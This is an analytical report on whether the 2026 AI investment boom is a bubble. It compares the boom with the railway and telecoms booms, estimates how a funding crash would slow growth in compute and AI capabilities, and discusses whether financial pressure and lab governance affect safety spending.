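The internet boom fits this pattern quite well. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then lost the whole gain by October 2002. Its beta, which measures how far it tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%, rose from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. The model predicts such a rise if a risk confined to technology companies becomes a risk to everyone. American productivity growth then rose from about 1% a year to 2.5% by 2004. However, Pástor and Veronesi use the same share prices to infer that adoption was complete in 2002, so some of the match is guaranteed by their method. Ordinary overoptimism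 could also have produced the rise and fall in prices.

The model fits AI less well in one respect, because its innovative companies are tiny compared with the economy, while AI companies already make up a large part of the American stock market. Investors may therefore already be demanding higher returns for the economy-wide risk. But if the mechanism is right, AI shares could crash because AI has started to matter to the whole economy, and such a crash would not be evidence that the technology had stalled.

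### Innovation in hot markets

Even an overpriced market could speed up innovation if it funds ideas that investors would normally reject. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004. It compared quarters when investors backed many start-ups with quarters when they backed fewer.

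| | Active quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing, before new money | $376m | $200m |
| Patents within three years of first funding (listed companies) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent within three years (listed companies) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

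Start-ups funded in active quarters failed more often, but the successful ones were worth more and produced more influential inventions. This suggests that investor carelessness alone doesn't explain the failures, since it should have made the successes worse too. Multiplying the share of start-ups that went public by the average value of those that did gives about $38m for each start-up funded in an active quarter, compared with $26m in a quiet one. This calculation leaves out acquisitions and the larger sums investors put in during active quarters.

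The values are still higher when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare companies that listed in the same year, so listing during a boom doesn't fully explain the difference. The same investors also made riskier choices when money was plentiful, though only the experienced ones had bigger successes as a result.

Good ideas might attract money, rather than money leading investors to take more risks. To separate these explanations, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. These funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with the quality of new inventions. But pension funds and universities often decide on buyout and venture investments together, so the two kinds of fund tend to raise more money at similar times. The effects were larger when the study used only the variation in venture funding that buyout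 fundraising predicted. This is fairly good evidence that plentiful capital changes what investors are willing to try, unless general optimism affected both kinds of fund and the start-ups' later fortunes.

The patent figures warrant more caution because they cover only companies that went public. These companies produced about 0.65 patents per start-up funded in active quarters and 0.70 in quiet ones. Most of the extra patents in active quarters therefore came from funding more than twice as many start-ups.

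In a separate theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain why hot markets may matter most for unusual ideas. A start-up that needs several rounds of funding can fail because investors lose interest before the idea has had a fair test. When investors expect money to stay plentiful, this risk is smaller and they can back more experimental projects. AI labs also rely on repeated funding rounds. But the start-ups in the data raised an average of $5.5m in their first round, and the effect came from trying many different ideas. Most of the money in the AI boom goes to a few companies building similar data centres and models.

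*Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) studied 1.17 million patents and found 74 cases between 1962 and 2017 of an industry spending a year in a "bubble". It counted an industry as in a bubble if its shares had at least doubled in two years, beaten the market by 100 percentage points and risen by more than 50% over five years. This definition could include some booms that the industry's later profits justified.

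Companies obtained about 15% more patents in a given field of technology during bubbles. Investors also valued each patent about 30% more highly, judging by how the company's shares moved when it received the patent. The total value of a company's patents was 40–50% higher, yet its profits over the next five years were no higher than usual. Heavily cited patents were as closely linked to profits as in normal times, so the patents weren't worse than others. Investors had paid too much for them, unless the profits took more than five years to arrive.

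Investors also ignored the damage to competitors. Normally, when a company innovates, its competitors lose sales and their shares fall. During bubbles, competitors still lost sales, but their shares barely moved. Haddad and colleagues suggest that each company's shareholders believed they had picked the winner. If investors in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX all believed this, the companies' combined value could exceed what the whole AI industry could earn, even if everyone agreed on the size of the industry.

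Recent reactions to AI news don't fit this pattern. Investors clearly noticed the threat to competitors when they sold shares in independent Chinese labs after Kimi K3 came out, and in legal publishers after Anthropic released its plugins. These few large falls don't rule out a bubble, but they are evidence against the kind that Haddad and colleagues describe.

### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's Railway Mania is one of the best-documented cases of investors losing money on a technology that worked. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives the length of the network and the construction cost and revenue per mile. Multiplying the length by each per-mile figure gives the totals in the last two rows.

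| | 1844 | 1847 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles in service | 2,240 | 3,945 | 6,621 |
| Construction cost per mile | £35,700 | £31,700 | £35,200 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £3,280 | £2,870 | £2,080 |
| Total construction cost | £80m | £125m | £233m |
| Total yearly revenue | £7.3m | £11.3m | £13.8m |

Between 1844 and 1850, railway companies spent about £153m on new lines and gained £6.4m of yearly revenue, a return of about 4% before they paid for coal or staff. Promoters had promised 10%, based on construction costs of about £20,000 a mile and yearly revenue of £2,000 a mile. An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

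The success of an earlier railway boom made the disaster of the 1840s more likely. Investors had rushed into railways in the 1830s, amid similar warnings about exaggerated promises and false accounts, and had done well, so they had some reason to ignore the sceptics in the 1840s.

Campbell nevertheless finds no bubble in the economic sense. In every week of the sample, differences in dividends, growth and risk explained the differences between companies' share prices, including those of railways. Odlyzko and Campbell can both be right, because comparing companies with one another won't reveal an error that investors make about all of them. The dividends could also mislead. Odlyzko describes how a company might have 250 miles of line open but pay dividends only on the shares that had funded 150 of them, because shareholders in an unfinished branch had to wait for theirs. The dividends looked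 generous until the remaining branches opened.

The rail network survived its investors' losses. The major lines kept paying dividends, though at a reduced level, revenue per mile started to recover in 1851, and trains still run on many of the routes. In another paper, Odlyzko puts investment in the 1840s mania at 15–20% of one year's GDP. The five hyperscalers' capital spending from 2024 to 2027, with the last two years estimated, comes to about 8% of one year's US GDP, and some of that spending is abroad.

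### American telecoms around 2000

American telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP, or roughly $150bn a year at the time. Companies laid fibre-optic cable for a surge in internet traffic that came later than expected. The carrier WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, then the largest American bankruptcy. Much of the new cable carried no traffic for years. Video streaming and cloud computing later used a good deal of it, often after new owners had bought it cheaply.

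Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. The slowdown was largest after the American technology boom of the 1990s, although that boom was small relative to the economy. They also found little evidence that growth was higher in the five years after a boom than during it, though this is a demanding test of whether booms raise later growth.

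In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the AI boom to be about half the size of the 1990s increase in technology investment. The hyperscalers' capital spending has roughly doubled since 2025, so that comparison is out of date. Aldasoro and colleagues also note that most of the investment in the 1990s came from companies that used computers, while this time it comes from technology companies. The losses from an AI crash could therefore fall on fewer companies, though their shareholders and lenders are spread across the financial system.

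### Chips are not fibre

Only part of the AI build-out is comparable to this useful leftover fibre, which people who are relaxed about an AI bubble often point to. If a crash left equipment idle for five years, a cable that lasts 30 years would still have five-sixths of its life left, while a server that lasts six years would have one-sixth.

Technical progress also affects fibre and chips differently. Engineers can increase the capacity of a buried cable by replacing the lasers and electronics at its ends, so idle fibre became more useful as that equipment improved, while better chips make older ones less competitive.

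Buildings, power connections and cooling systems last longer than chips, which makes them more like railways and fibre. A rule of thumb puts the building at a quarter of a data centre's cost, so very roughly $200bn of the hyperscalers' $800bn of capex in 2026 would go on longer-lasting assets. Trained models, research and experienced engineers would also survive a crash, although models go out of date even faster than chips.

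On the other hand, AI chips might never sit idle as the fibre did. Because the chips are cheap to run, a bankrupt owner's creditors would probably rent them out for whatever customers would pay. An AI crash could therefore lead to a few years of very cheap computing instead of decades of cheap infrastructure.

### Testing for an AI bubble

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) proposes testing each part of the AI industry separately, because chip designers can be fairly priced while small software companies are not. The framework covers which companies depend on AI, whether expected profits justify share prices, how those prices move, how much hype and share issuance there is, and whether capital spending can pay for itself.

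The test of expected profits measures the gap between a share's price and its estimated value. As with Peterson's figures, the estimate depends heavily on the return investors require. The revenue forecast that justified Anthropic's May valuation at a 15% required return would make the company worth more than twice as much at 10%, so analysts who used the same forecast but different required returns would disagree about whether the company was underpriced.

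Tests of price movements avoid this problem by looking for explosive growth, in which each rise tends to lead to a larger one. But a company's price can also grow explosively because its revenue does. Anthropic's valuation would look explosive on such a test, but its revenue rose faster. At its listing price, the company was worth about 22 times its annualised revenue, down from up to 37 times in September 2025. Wang and Chen also cite research finding that sharp rises in an industry's share prices make a crash more likely but don't reliably predict lower average returns.

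Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They see more danger in privately owned AI labs, AI software companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects than in the largest infrastructure companies, which already have high revenue and profit margins. They base this conclusion mainly on published figures, and they present their statistical tests largely as a plan for future research.

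Events since their paper came out in May have strengthened both sides of the argument. Anthropic has been short of computing power, whereas telecoms companies in 2001 had far more fibre than their customers used. But companies have also sold shares on an enormous scale, which often happens when prices are high, and suppliers have lent money to their own customers, which makes some of the industry's revenue less convincing.

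A simpler check, based on the railway figures, is whether each new unit of capacity earns as much as the last. Anthropic passes so far, because its revenue has grown much faster than its spending on computing and infrastructure. This is the best argument that demand is keeping up with construction, at least at one very successful lab. But most of the capacity Anthropic has ordered has yet to arrive. Railway revenue per mile was still rising in 1845, the year share prices peaked, and then fell for five years as the new lines opened.

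## How far capital sets the pace of AI development

Investors' money speeds up AI development only after companies have turned it into working chips and researchers have used them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures the AI industry, estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that a one-gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build. If a company raised money for such a site in December 2026, the full gigawatt would be running around the start of 2029. Until then, extra money mostly changes who uses the chips that already exist.

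### From an investor's money to a better model

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38bn up front and $0.9bn a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These figures are rough, as the estimates for Meta's Hyperion campus imply $50bn or more per gigawatt. The table shows each step the money goes through and how long it takes. Companies work on several steps at once, so adding the times together would overstate the total.

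| Step | Time needed | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the money | Days for a listed company, months for a private round | Lenders willing to fund unfinished sites |
| Get the chips | About 6 months from existing factories, 2 years if a factory has to expand, 4–5 years for a new one | Memory, through 2027 |
| Build the site | About 2 years for one gigawatt | Construction workers |
| Supply the power | 2–3 years for a large new power plant | Grid connections |
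| Install the chips | Weeks to 3 months | Cooling and power equipment |
| Develop a model | Several months or more | Compute for experiments |

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the scarcest of these in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory became the bottleneck after TSMC expanded its packaging lines. Processors could become the next bottleneck as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to a manufacturing process that other products also need.

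Money solves some of these shortages much faster than others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor capacity. They can get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, but they can't get much more memory that way because they already buy nearly all of it. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. But these machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a factory then needs time to install them and get them working well, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

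Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from breaking ground to reaching one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. xAI's Colossus 2 had the shortest schedule, at a projected 12 months. Large sites open in stages, so some of their compute is available before the whole site is finished. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after it gets its roof, provided the cooling and power equipment is ready.

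The Bank of England warned in July that a lack of grid connections and workers could limit construction. Late deliveries, which caused Microsoft's $5bn capex cut, are a small example of a physical limit.

### Who gets the compute

A lab that can't wait two years for a new data centre can rent chips that are already running, which can take weeks but doesn't add to the world's supply. When Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, it gained the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of compute, and xAI lost the use of them. With many companies competing for existing chips, rental prices rose by around 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

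Labs had plenty of room to gain compute by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. The rest ran other companies' models, advertising systems, and tools for tasks such as biology and robotics. OpenAI's compute could therefore grow about fourfold a year while the world's total grew only threefold.

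This can't last long, because if two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those rates, they will have over 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as chip factories and builders can add capacity. For now, extra capital speeds up the leading labs more than it speeds up the industry as a whole.

Labs also must divide their compute between customers and research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1bn on research compute in 2025 and $2.7bn on serving customers. Only a small share of research compute goes into the training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and 23% for MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that the labs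 never release.

A lab that combined Anthropic's division of compute with OpenAI's would put 40 cents of each extra dollar of compute into serving customers, 54 cents into experiments and other research, and 6 cents into final training runs. If it ran short of money, it could therefore still train a much larger model for a while by raising the share of research compute used for final runs from 10% to 50%. This would give those runs five times as much compute without new chips. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training compute growing fivefold a year, so the shift would cover one year of normal growth. But the lab would lose nearly half of its other research, and its later models would probably suffer.

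### How spending turns into compute

The amount of compute that companies buy each year depends on how much they spend and how much each dollar buys:

> growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Epoch AI measured the second factor, performance per dollar, from the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year after adjusting for inflation, or 1.45-fold without the adjustment. Capex figures are not adjusted for inflation, so 1.45 is the number to use with them.

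The five hyperscalers' capex grew 1.69-fold in 2025. Multiplying that by 1.45 gives 2.45, close to the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in the computing power of chips sold since 2024. The June forecast was for capex to grow 1.98-fold in 2026. The table shows what different growth rates would mean if companies kept them up.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute bought | Time until yearly purchases are ten times as large |
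|---|---|---|
| 1.98-fold (2026 forecast) | 2.9-fold | 2.2 years |
| 1.69-fold (2025) | 2.5-fold | 2.6 years |
| 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 4.2 years |
| None | 1.45-fold | 6.2 years |

The last row is the least certain because it depends entirely on better chips. Epoch AI's 90% range for the inflation-adjusted growth in compute per dollar is 1.36 to 1.66 times a year. If spending only kept up with inflation, a tenfold increase in compute would take 7.5 years at the bottom of that range and 4.5 years at the top. The gains are also uneven. Compute per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

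The two factors also affect each other. If memory makers can't produce more, doubling the money spent on chips will raise prices as well as output, and each dollar will buy less. This may already be happening in 2026. Capex has roughly doubled, but Epoch AI sees no matching acceleration in the computing power of chips sold, and it sees some weak signs of a slowdown. Those signs could be chance or a lull before Nvidia started selling Rubin chips in volume. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the money also goes on land, leases and power contracts for later years.

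### Why spending can't keep doubling

Epoch AI expects total AI capex to approach $1tn in 2026, which is almost 1% of the world's economic output and 3% of US GDP. If it were $1tn in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8tn in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP, and $32tn in 2032, about as much as all of today's US GDP.

Once the labs were using most of the world's supply of compute, doubling spending every year would not be enough to keep their compute growing fourfold a year. With chips improving 1.45-fold a year, spending would have to grow nearly 2.8-fold a year and would pass $20tn in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

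The same problem applies to single training sites. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, compares the roughly 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. That is about a 160-fold increase in computing power in four years. At Epoch AI's $38bn per gigawatt, the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site would cost around $46bn. Another 160-fold increase by 2030 would cost roughly 36 times as much even with better chips, or about $1.6tn for one site, which is twice what the five hyperscalers are spending in total in 2026.

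Longer lead times could slow spending earlier. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that investors would rather expand in stages, seeing whether customers paid before deciding whether to continue, than risk hundreds of billions of dollars at once. Small expansions need only rented chips, but larger ones need new buildings, still larger ones need power plants, and the largest need chip factories. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time. On the trend at the time, a lab would have had $1tn worth of compute around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

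So far investors have been less patient than this argument requires. OpenAI planned to spend about $50bn on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic has signed commitments that run to 2045. Companies in a hurry have also built faster than usual. For example, xAI finished the first Colossus site in 122 days. The argument about the size of the economy is harder to rebut, because even eager investors and fast builders cannot spend more than the economy produces.

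Financial analysts seem to expect slower growth well before 2030. Their average forecast for the hyperscalers' capex in 2028 rose from under $600bn in December 2025 to over $1tn by July 2026, according to the Bank of England. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 is $1.09tn, so either the analysts expected almost no growth between 2027 and 2028 or their forecasts were still too low, as they have repeatedly been.

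AI development would continue even if spending grew more slowly. Companies would still add chips every year, the chips would still improve, and researchers could keep training new models with the compute they had.

### Better algorithms and AI researchers

Labs also make progress by getting more out of the same chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the decline at about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a test that cost $1,300 to run one year would cost $100 the next.

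A 13-fold fall in cost doesn't mean that the best models become 13 times as capable. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. Dividing 13 by the 1.45-fold gain in chips leaves a ninefold fall from better software, smaller models and lower profit margins. Making a known ability cheaper is also usually easier than reaching a new one, because developers can copy methods that already work and train small models on the output of large ones.

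Researchers often measure progress at the frontier in "effective compute", which is the amount of physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year and the compute in the largest training runs about fourfold, which implies that algorithms become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. If spending stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at that rate, physical compute would still grow 1.45-fold a year and effective compute 3.6-fold (1.45 × 2.5). A tenfold gain in effective compute would then take 1.8 years instead of one.

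But researchers discover better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also use compute. If algorithmic progress slowed by the same proportion as compute growth, the tenfold gain would take about 3.7 years. The effect of a funding slowdown therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can keep finding improvements without a growing supply of chips.

AI systems could help by doing more of the research themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. However, these agents run on the same kinds of chips that the researchers use for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of good data and the compute needed for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. If agents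 could design ten times as many experiments but the lab could run only as many as before, most of the designs would wait. The agents could still help by choosing better experiments.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes a middle case in which quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. By the same rule, halving research compute would slow progress by about 29%. The paper models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts in every scientific field. Over that period, research becomes ten times as productive for the same amount of compute, because the AI doing the research keeps improving.

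In that model, progress would speed up even if nobody bought another chip. Suppose the whole period would take 24 months with a fixed amount of compute. If compute kept doubling every six months, as the paper assumes, its equation gives about 15 months. A freeze in new compute would therefore add about nine months in this example. The rule connecting compute to progress is an assumption, though, and a stronger link would make the delay longer.

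### How much a compute slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, predicted much longer delays. They used METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their model has two equations:

> Y = F(A × C)
>
> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

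Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas.

Over time, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute (E). For example, if λ/β is 0.5 and experiment compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms become twice as efficient each year, because 4^0.5 is 2. If experiment compute only doubles each year, efficiency grows about 1.4-fold. Slower growth in compute therefore slows the growth of both parts of effective compute.

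Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues show that, in their model, this makes the two growth rates proportional, so if compute grows at half the exponential rate, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. For example, if compute had been growing fivefold a year, halving the rate would reduce that to about 2.2-fold a year, and fivefold growth would take two years.

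Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Once each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons. Adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute raised that to 95%. The largest models did slightly worse than the slope predicted, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

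One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. This slowdown would delay when models could complete one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. The delay for 80% reliability would be seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown begins.

These dates are too late because they assume a seven-month doubling time, and models have improved much faster than that. According to the Bank of England, by early 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2023 at around four months. By the summer, the best models could complete 16-hour tasks with a 50% success rate. Tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, are 3.4 doublings away. The new calculations below apply Whitfill and colleagues' rule from that starting point.

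| Doubling time before a slowdown | Time from 16 hours to one month | If compute grew half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 47 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 27 months |

A slowdown that began immediately would delay AI's ability to complete one-month tasks by about two years on the old trend but only about one year on the new one.

The acceleration also casts doubt on the rule itself. Time horizons started doubling faster without a similar acceleration in training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024, and Epoch AI's index of model capabilities then went from gaining 6 points a year to 14. New methods evidently changed how much capability labs get from their compute, and could change it again in either direction.

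Whitfill and colleagues also assume that only experiments limit algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that it needs few extra chips. In an appendix, they add researchers to the model. Suppose researchers and experiments contribute equally to algorithms, λ/β is 1, and both inputs have been growing at the same rate. If compute then grew half as fast but research labour kept growing at the same rate, progress would slow by 37.5% instead of 50%. If AI agents made research labour grow much faster, they could cancel the slowdown. The one- and two-year delays are therefore most plausible if AI researchers need a lot of compute for experiments.

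### What stops first if funding dries up

The weakest borrowers would lose their funding first. Lenders already prefer finished buildings to construction sites, as Brill has noted, so developers without a strong tenant would struggle to start new projects. Neoclouds would find it hard to refinance loans as they came due. Labs would have to postpone share sales or accept much lower prices.

Hyperscalers would probably start by cutting projects they hadn't yet signed for, such as later buildings on a campus. Labs would have a strong reason to cut research before service to customers, because customers bring in money immediately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply reduce their spending on larger models if the investments don't earn enough revenue. Progress would then depend more on algorithms.

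A lot of compute would still arrive if investors pulled back. Lenders funded Hyperion's buildings upfront, for example, although Meta still has to pay for the chips. Amazon has a credit line for equipment that runs into 2028. OpenAI mostly rents its compute on long-term contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If OpenAI couldn't pay, its suppliers could be left with unpaid contracts.

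The table gives new estimates of how the world's stock of AI compute would respond to a fall in chip spending at the start of 2027. The calculations start from Epoch AI's estimate that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. They assume that annual compute sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, which brings the stock to about 53 million, and that chips keep improving 1.45-fold a year.

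| Chip spending from 2027 | Stock at end of 2027 | Stock at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 137 million | 345 million |
| Stays at its 2026 level | 102 million | 172 million |
| Halves, then stays there | 78 million | 113 million |
| Falls by 80%, then stays there | 63 million | 77 million |

Even if spending halved, the world would have about 45% more AI compute at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, time horizons would then grow about 40% as fast as they would have without the cut, so a four-month doubling time would become about ten months. This calculation doesn't include the retirement of old chips or the likely fall in chip prices, which would let the remaining money buy more chips. Nvidia's high margins give it room to cut prices.

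### Who would fail, and who would buy the chips

Heavily indebted neoclouds such as CoreWeave, whose bonds were already yielding 15% in early November, are the most likely to fail. An independent lab would be in danger if its revenue stopped growing while its compute bills kept rising, as Anthropic's contracts require. Suppliers that had lent to these customers would lose the loans and future sales.

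Hyperscalers would be the most obvious buyers of a failed company's chips. They have the buildings, the customers and income from other businesses. The five hyperscalers already owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A lab with strong revenue could also rent the chips from the failed company's lenders.

Most of the world's AI compute therefore wouldn't need to change hands in a crash, and the part that did would probably go to fewer, richer owners, who might use it to train larger models. A crash that bankrupted several companies could make compute cheaper for the leading lab, as long as it still had money to spend.

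### The Bank of England's crash scenario

In July the Bank of England modelled what would happen to Britain if investors decided that AI would be less productive and less profitable than they had thought. In the scenario, American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, corporate credit spreads widen by 3.5 percentage points and the dollar stays weak. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. Wider credit spreads cause about half of that fall, and lower share prices cause just over a third. The Bank judged that British banks could withstand the scenario because they had passed tougher tests.

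The scenario covers the British economy and doesn't include an estimate of how much AI companies would cut their spending, but we can use its numbers to see how much harder raising money would become. After a 45% fall in its share price, a company has to issue 82% more shares to raise the same amount. AI shares would probably fall further than the market, since bad news about AI starts the crash.

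Borrowing would also become much more expensive. An interest rate 3.5 percentage points higher would push the yearly repayments on Hyperion's debt just above Meta's rent, so a similar project would need a higher rent or more money from shareholders. Government bond yields might fall in a crash and offset some of the increase.

Hyperscalers could keep building on a large scale even if they couldn't raise any outside money. Their capex for 2027 is estimated at $1,090bn, and Brill forecasts a $200bn shortfall. They could therefore fund $890bn themselves, which is more than the roughly $800bn they are spending in 2026. With better chips, that $890bn would buy about 1.6 times as much compute as in 2026.

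This is a best case. The two forecasts come from different sources, some of the companies also have bonds to repay, and Microsoft's spare cash can't pay for Oracle's data centres. A crash would also reduce the income of companies that sell advertising or rent compute to labs. If it cut the hyperscalers' operating cash by a fifth, they could spend about $710bn, some 11% less than in 2026. Managers might cut spending further to please shareholders. But a loss of outside funding would by itself slow the growth of the hyperscalers' spending much more than it would shrink the total. Neoclouds and independent labs don't have comparable operating cash to fall back on.

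### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The autumn of 2026 was a mild test of how AI companies respond to falling share prices. The Nasdaq 100 index dropped 13% between early October and mid-November, less than a third of the fall in the Bank of England's scenario. In its November report, the Bank of England said investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly. It linked the volatility to uncertainty about how quickly companies would build data centres and how much profit those data centres would bring. Higher energy prices and interest rates were also unsettling investors, so AI wasn't the only cause.

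The fall didn't cut off funding. Meta still sold bonds in November, though at a wider spread, and Anthropic completed its listing. CoreWeave's high bond yield shows that investors were much less willing to lend to a weaker company. The Bank found only limited spillovers from one market to another.

Capex plans hardly changed either. When the hyperscalers reported results in late October, after share prices had started to fall, Amazon and Alphabet both said they would spend substantially more in 2027. Only Microsoft cut its plans for the year, for reasons unrelated to funding. However, some of the worst share-price losses came in November, after those reports. Companies usually update their spending plans with their quarterly results, so most investors won't find out until late January 2027 whether the November losses changed any plans.

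## Whether financial pressure reduces safety spending

A lab's safety budget pays for researchers who study how models can go wrong, the compute for their experiments, and the people who test models before release. Most of this work brings in little revenue, so a lab with rising bills and shareholders to please has a reason to cut safety spending, though it also has reasons to protect it. Few figures exist on what labs spend on safety, so the argument over whether financial pressure reduces it depends heavily on how labs are governed and on models of competition.

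### How investors' interests reach a budget

Investors rarely vote on a safety budget. Their most direct influence is through board seats, and at Anthropic that influence was limited even before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous online post, reports that preferred shareholders elected only one of the seven directors. They probably also had powers under an agreement that Anthropic had not published.

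Contracts probably matter more. Some of the money that Google and Amazon promised Anthropic depends on its revenue or computing capacity. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could put Anthropic in default on others. For example, a lab that expects $100bn of revenue and owes $80bn for compute has $20bn left for staff and everything else. If revenue comes in 10% lower and the lab can't borrow, it has to halve that $20bn, which includes safety researchers' salaries. Their experiments might be cut less, because the lab has to pay for idle chips anyway and can let safety researchers use them at almost no extra cost.

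A lab that expects to raise more money also has to think about what the next investors will look at. Those investors can compare revenue growth and benchmark scores across labs, but they can't easily compare how well each lab understands its own models.

Employees feel the same pressure through their shares. If extra safety work lowers the share price by 10%, an engineer with $5m of stock loses $500,000 on paper. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). An independent review found that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of a safety concern. The episode is still good evidence that staff and investors together can defeat a board that holds all the formal power.

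Anthropic's public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, according to a filing quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They can still sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise capital and hire staff.

### What the special structures can block

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This protects directors who turn down profit for the public's sake. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse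 Elon Musk's very high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors besides the price.

The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest, and members of the public can't sue over the balance directors choose. A board could cut safety research by half and argue that staying competitive serves humanity better.

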